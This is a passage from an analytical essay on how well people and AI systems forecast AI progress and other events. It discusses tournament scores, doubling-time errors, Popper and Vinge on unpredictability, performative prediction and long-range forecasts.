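| What people want to forecast | Past data | Stable laws | Time until the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| River levels | Often decades of regular measurements | Yes, though people alter rivers | Hours to weeks |
| Electricity demand | Detailed and frequent | Partly, since habits and technology change | Hours to days |
| Large earthquakes | Few cases, and little data on stress deep underground | Yes, but only partly understood | Often decades or longer |
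| Economic growth | About 300 quarters since 1950 | No, since policies and industries change | Months, followed by revisions |
| Coups and wars | Few cases, many of them unlike each other | No | Months to years |

AI is most likely to repeat its success with weather on questions like those in the first two rows of the table. Many of the questions people ask language-model forecasters are closer to the last two. A language model can draw on written history and news to make up for some of the missing data, but to forecast a coup, for example, it can't be trained on a hundred thousand comparable cases.

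## Whether rapid AI progress makes the future harder to predict

Unlike the weather, politics, business and science aren't governed by fixed laws, and AI may be changing all three. That casts doubt on premise 4, that forecasters improve faster than the world becomes harder to predict. This section starts with forecasts of AI itself, where change has been fastest.

### How well people have forecast AI

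In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to resolve. On four questions about AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
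|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives a 2.3% chance to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. But the four results aren't independent. Rapid progress in language models produced all of them, so anyone who failed to foresee it would have done badly on every row. The participants also overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

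People have long forecast AI badly. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, with no visible difference between experts and non-experts. A 2016 survey, in which 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, seemed to be an exception. About seven years later, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the results and found that the researchers' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six.

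Researchers answered the same questions again in summer 2022 and did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, reached five that they had placed four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that many people give whatever delay sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of the year. Someone who always answered "about six years" would have seemed very accurate in 2016 but not in 2022. The surveys partly support this explanation, since the typical predicted date moved three years later in the six years between them, half the shift that a fixed delay would produce.

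### Forecasts for 2026

By 2025, forecasters had seen AI beat expectations several times, but most still underestimated its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a large panel that regularly answers questions about AI.

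Some forecasts also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described extremely fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
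|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: best score on a software test by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Todd, August 2025: best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
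| Expert panel, spring 2026: longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |

The panel's forecast in the last row was nearly out of date before the survey closed on 11 May.

Ajeya Cotra had a similar experience. On 14 January she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, half her forecast, with ten months left in the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours. METR's results in November put recent models at about 40 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but 40 hours is at the top of her January range and well below 100, so she may have overcorrected.

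Other forecasters also changed direction. FutureSearch tracked when well-known forecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. During 2025, only Todd moved to an earlier date, while several others moved to later ones. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date made it earlier.

Forecasters still disagree despite having more evidence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI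 would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an explosion in its abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave more than 50%. They mainly disagreed about how far AI research can speed itself up without more chips, which existing data can't settle.

### Half a month's error in the doubling time

Todd traces many of the early errors to uncertainty about one trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. Small errors like these become large when people extrapolate for several years.

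Suppose AI can complete 40-hour tasks today, and the best estimate is that this length doubles every four months, give or take half a month. This range is realistic, since Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 431 hours | 4,637 hours | 49,930 hours |
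| 4 months | 320 hours | 2,560 hours | 20,480 hours |
| 4.5 months | 254 hours | 1,613 hours | 10,240 hours |

The three-year forecasts range from about 5 to 25 years of human work, at 2,000 working hours a year. The highest forecast is 1.7 times the lowest after one year and 4.9 times after three. With linear growth, an error of one-eighth in the yearly increase would still be an error of one-eighth in the total increase after three years.

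Even a perfect estimate of past growth wouldn't remove the uncertainty, because growth also varies from year to year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) separates the two sources of error for technologies that follow an exponential trend with random shocks. In its simplest form, with error measured in doublings, the result is:

Average squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a year's shock, τ is the lead time in years, and m is the number of years of past data. The τ term comes from shocks that build up after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the growth rate, and it is the larger of the two when τ exceeds m.

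If a typical shock is half a doubling and there are two years of data, a three-year forecast will typically be off by 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.6. Seven years of data would reduce that to a factor of about two, but only if the growth rate stayed the same. AI's growth rate apparently rose in 2024, so forecasters have to choose between a short record of the current trend and a longer record that includes an older trend.

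Fast growth does, however, make it easier to predict when AI will pass a given threshold. Going from 40-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks requires 5.6 doublings. That would take 20 months at the fastest rate in the table and 25 at the slowest, a gap of less than half a year. If the doubling time were about a year, with the same percentage error, the gap would be about 17 months. A forecaster may therefore have a good idea of the timing but little idea of what AI will be able to do on a given date. The state of the world on a given date usually matters more for planning a career or a pension.

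### Popper: nobody can know tomorrow's discoveries today

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new discoveries. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who could work out next year's discovery today would already have made it.

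Popper accepted that some social forecasting is possible, such as economists' predictions of what would follow under stated conditions. His argument is also compatible with predicting that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. For example, we can estimate how likely someone is to find a proof by 2030, or work out what would follow if a company found a cheap way to store electricity, without knowing the proof or the storage method.

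The argument still applies to AI forecasters. If the same kinds of model do both forecasting and research, a model that could predict the next breakthrough in detail would already have made it. Improving the models that forecast also improves the models whose research they have to predict.

If discoveries that upset forecasts arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year, then:

Chance of none within t years = e^(−rt)

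If discoveries that upset forecasts arrive at random, on average once per decade, a five-year forecast has a 61% chance of avoiding them. If faster research doubles that rate, the chance drops to 37%, and only forecasts of two and a half years or less keep at least a 61% chance. Real discoveries don't arrive at such a steady average rate, and many of them don't affect most forecasts. But the example shows how much AI forecasters might have to improve just to keep forecasts as reliable as they are now.

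### Vinge: forecasting minds greater than ours

In the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that our models of the future will stop working once minds greater than ours exist, because those minds will make the important decisions. A person would have to be about as intelligent as such a mind to predict everything it would do.

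When we know a capable mind's goal, its skill can make the result easier to predict, even if we can't foresee the steps. For example, an amateur chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can be almost certain that the grandmaster will beat another amateur. This works well in chess because both players want to win and the rules define winning. It works less well if nobody is sure what an AI will pursue, or if several equally capable AIs have conflicting aims.

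Vinge's argument also concerns human forecasters. An AI forecaster as capable as the AIs making the decisions would be much like people now, who try to predict others like themselves. Superforecasters do that with some success over a few months. Premise 4 is most at risk if forecasting systems lag behind the systems that plan strategies, invent technologies and run companies. That could happen because forecasting gives slower feedback for training than programming or mathematics does.

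### Base rates from a slower world

Forecasters rely heavily on base rates, which are useful only while the process behind them stays roughly the same. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025, people had solved one. A forecaster using that record would have put the chance of another solution in the following year at about 4%.

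Experts expected AI to help, but not by much in the near future. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year. OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026, after 88 hours of work. One 6% event would prove little, but Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the old base rate for mathematics clearly no longer applies.

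Most base rates seem to have held so far. Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than either assuming that nothing would change or assuming that the current trend would continue. Even the median of everyone's forecasts didn't beat assuming that the trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

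AI has advanced unevenly. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored ten predictions she had made in January about what AI would be able to do. By August, AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics and roughly on track in video, but no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Because the pace varies between tasks, a forecaster can't correct the predictions by speeding them all up equally.

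Researchers could test premise 4 more directly by asking the same kinds of question every year, at the same lead time, and tracking the Brier scores of superforecasters and markets. Rising (worse) scores from equally good forecasters would suggest a less predictable world. ForecastBench's market questions got harder between April and August 2026, but its pool of questions had changed, so we can't tell from this whether the world became less predictable.

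### Forecasts that change the outcome

A trusted forecast that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money and cause the failure. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives everyday examples. A bank's estimate of a customer's creditworthiness determines the customer's interest rate, which changes the customer's finances. The house price estimates published by the property website Zillow affect what the houses sell for.

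As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority and their reactions would make it wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued against this in 1954, and Herbert Simon made a similar argument about elections the same year.

Their answer is easiest to see with a traffic forecast. Suppose a bridge has a 90% chance of a jam when nobody forecasts one, and more drivers avoid it the stronger the warning:

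Chance of a jam = 0.9 − 0.6 × forecast

If the radio announces 90%, the chance falls to 36%, and the forecast is badly wrong. But if it announces 56%, the chance is also about 56%. An accurate forecast always exists as long as the chance doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. The true chance can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0% to 100%.

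If people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no single forecast that matches the probability it produces. Suppose a government strengthens its defences only if the forecast chance of an attack is above 50%, which cuts the real chance from 80% to 10%. Any forecast up to 50% is too low, and any higher forecast is far too high. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can stay calibrated even then by randomising. In this example, a forecaster could randomly announce 50% in 57% of cases and 51% in the rest. Attacks would then follow about half of these forecasts, all of which are close to 50%. Perdomo also shows that learning algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently from experience.

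Morgenstern was therefore wrong if accuracy only means calibration. But Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast of this kind can be useless. People in a town might trust a forecaster so completely that each bank fails with exactly the probability announced. Announcing 50% for every bank would then be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25, but nobody could use it to tell which banks were in danger. Announcing 0% would save every bank and announcing 100% would ruin every bank, yet both forecasts would be calibrated and get a perfect Brier score of 0.

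Existing tests of AI forecasters mostly avoid this problem, because few people act on a forecast submitted to ForecastBench. If governments and investors come to rely on a few AI systems, those systems' forecasts will influence far more of the events they describe. A useful warning may then get a bad score, for example if a forecast of famine brings enough food aid to prevent the famine.

### Forecasting decades ahead

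Faster AI progress has the most time to upset long-range forecasts, and there is little evidence about how accurate such forecasts are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that many old forecasts are too vague to score. However, Philip Tetlock asked experts some precise questions in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of these questions resolved in 2022.

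Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, report on forecasts of which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives the results as the area under a curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster rated an event that happened as more likely than one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. On nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Border changes were harder to forecast, and even the five-year forecasts scored only 0.86.

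These are remarkable scores for forecasts 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about things that change slowly, which suit long-range forecasting. As they acknowledge, it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build nuclear weapons. They also list small samples and a flawed probability scale among the study's weaknesses. AUC measures only how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, so a forecaster could score well with probabilities that were all far too high.

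The study's formula for adding up risk over time shows how much long-range forecasts depend on stable conditions. If an event has a chance f each year, independently of other years, then:

Chance within T years = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A risk of 1% a year adds up to 22% over 25 years, or 33% if the yearly risk rises to 2% after the first decade. A forecaster in 1988 could reasonably assume that a country would still need many years to build a nuclear bomb in 2010. If AI speeds up engineering and research, fewer things will change slowly enough for forecasters to make such assumptions.

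AI forecasters already have this problem. When FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, it described this as extraordinarily hard without a transformative acceleration from AI. Its forecast about colds therefore depends partly on a forecast of AI. Suppose the chance of halving the rate is 5% without AGI and 40% with it. The expert panel's median answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which makes the overall chance 12%. Someone who shares Patel's expectations and puts the chance of AGI at 90% would get 36.5% from the same medical assumptions.

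It is hard to know when to trust such answers. When Alexander set aside the AI forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty, he also argued in Astral Codex Ten that AI experts had previously beaten superforecasters on AI. The results of the 2022 tournament support him on test scores and the mathematics olympiad. But a treaty also depends on two governments, so knowing AI well is less of an advantage in predicting one. Alexander also wants the treaty to happen, which gives him a reason to doubt a low number. If the campaign's funders believed the forecasts and stopped paying for it, that could help make the forecasts come true.

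### What AI could make easier to predict

AI could also make some events more predictable, most simply through monitoring. Much of the information that would help is already in local newspapers, shipping records and satellite images that nobody has time to study. An AI that checks them every day might notice a food shortage or a military build-up weeks before human analysts do. But governments that want to hide such events can learn to hide them from AI too.

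Better models can improve forecasts where good data exist, as they have with hurricanes. AI decision-makers may also be easier to study than human ones, because researchers can run a copy of a model on the same situation a thousand times, which they can't do with a president. But if many companies use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at the same time. Individual errors would no longer cancel out, which could cause a rare but much larger shock.

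Control could have the largest effect on predictability. The temperature in a heated room is easy to predict even when the weather isn't, because a thermostat corrects each change. If it removes 90% of every disturbance, a 10°C drop outside lowers the room temperature by only 1°C. AI could similarly stabilize electricity grids, traffic or outbreaks of disease, where most people agree on the outcome they want. In politics people don't agree, and whoever controls an outcome well enough to make it predictable has power over everyone it affects. Rivals with their own AI would also push for different outcomes.

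These gains depend on how far ahead a forecast extends. Monitoring mostly gives weeks or months of warning, while a longer-range forecast leaves more time for new discoveries to make it wrong. Faster AI progress may therefore improve forecasts for the next few months but make the world of 2040 harder to predict than it would have been without AI, unless someone gains enough control to determine what that world will be like.
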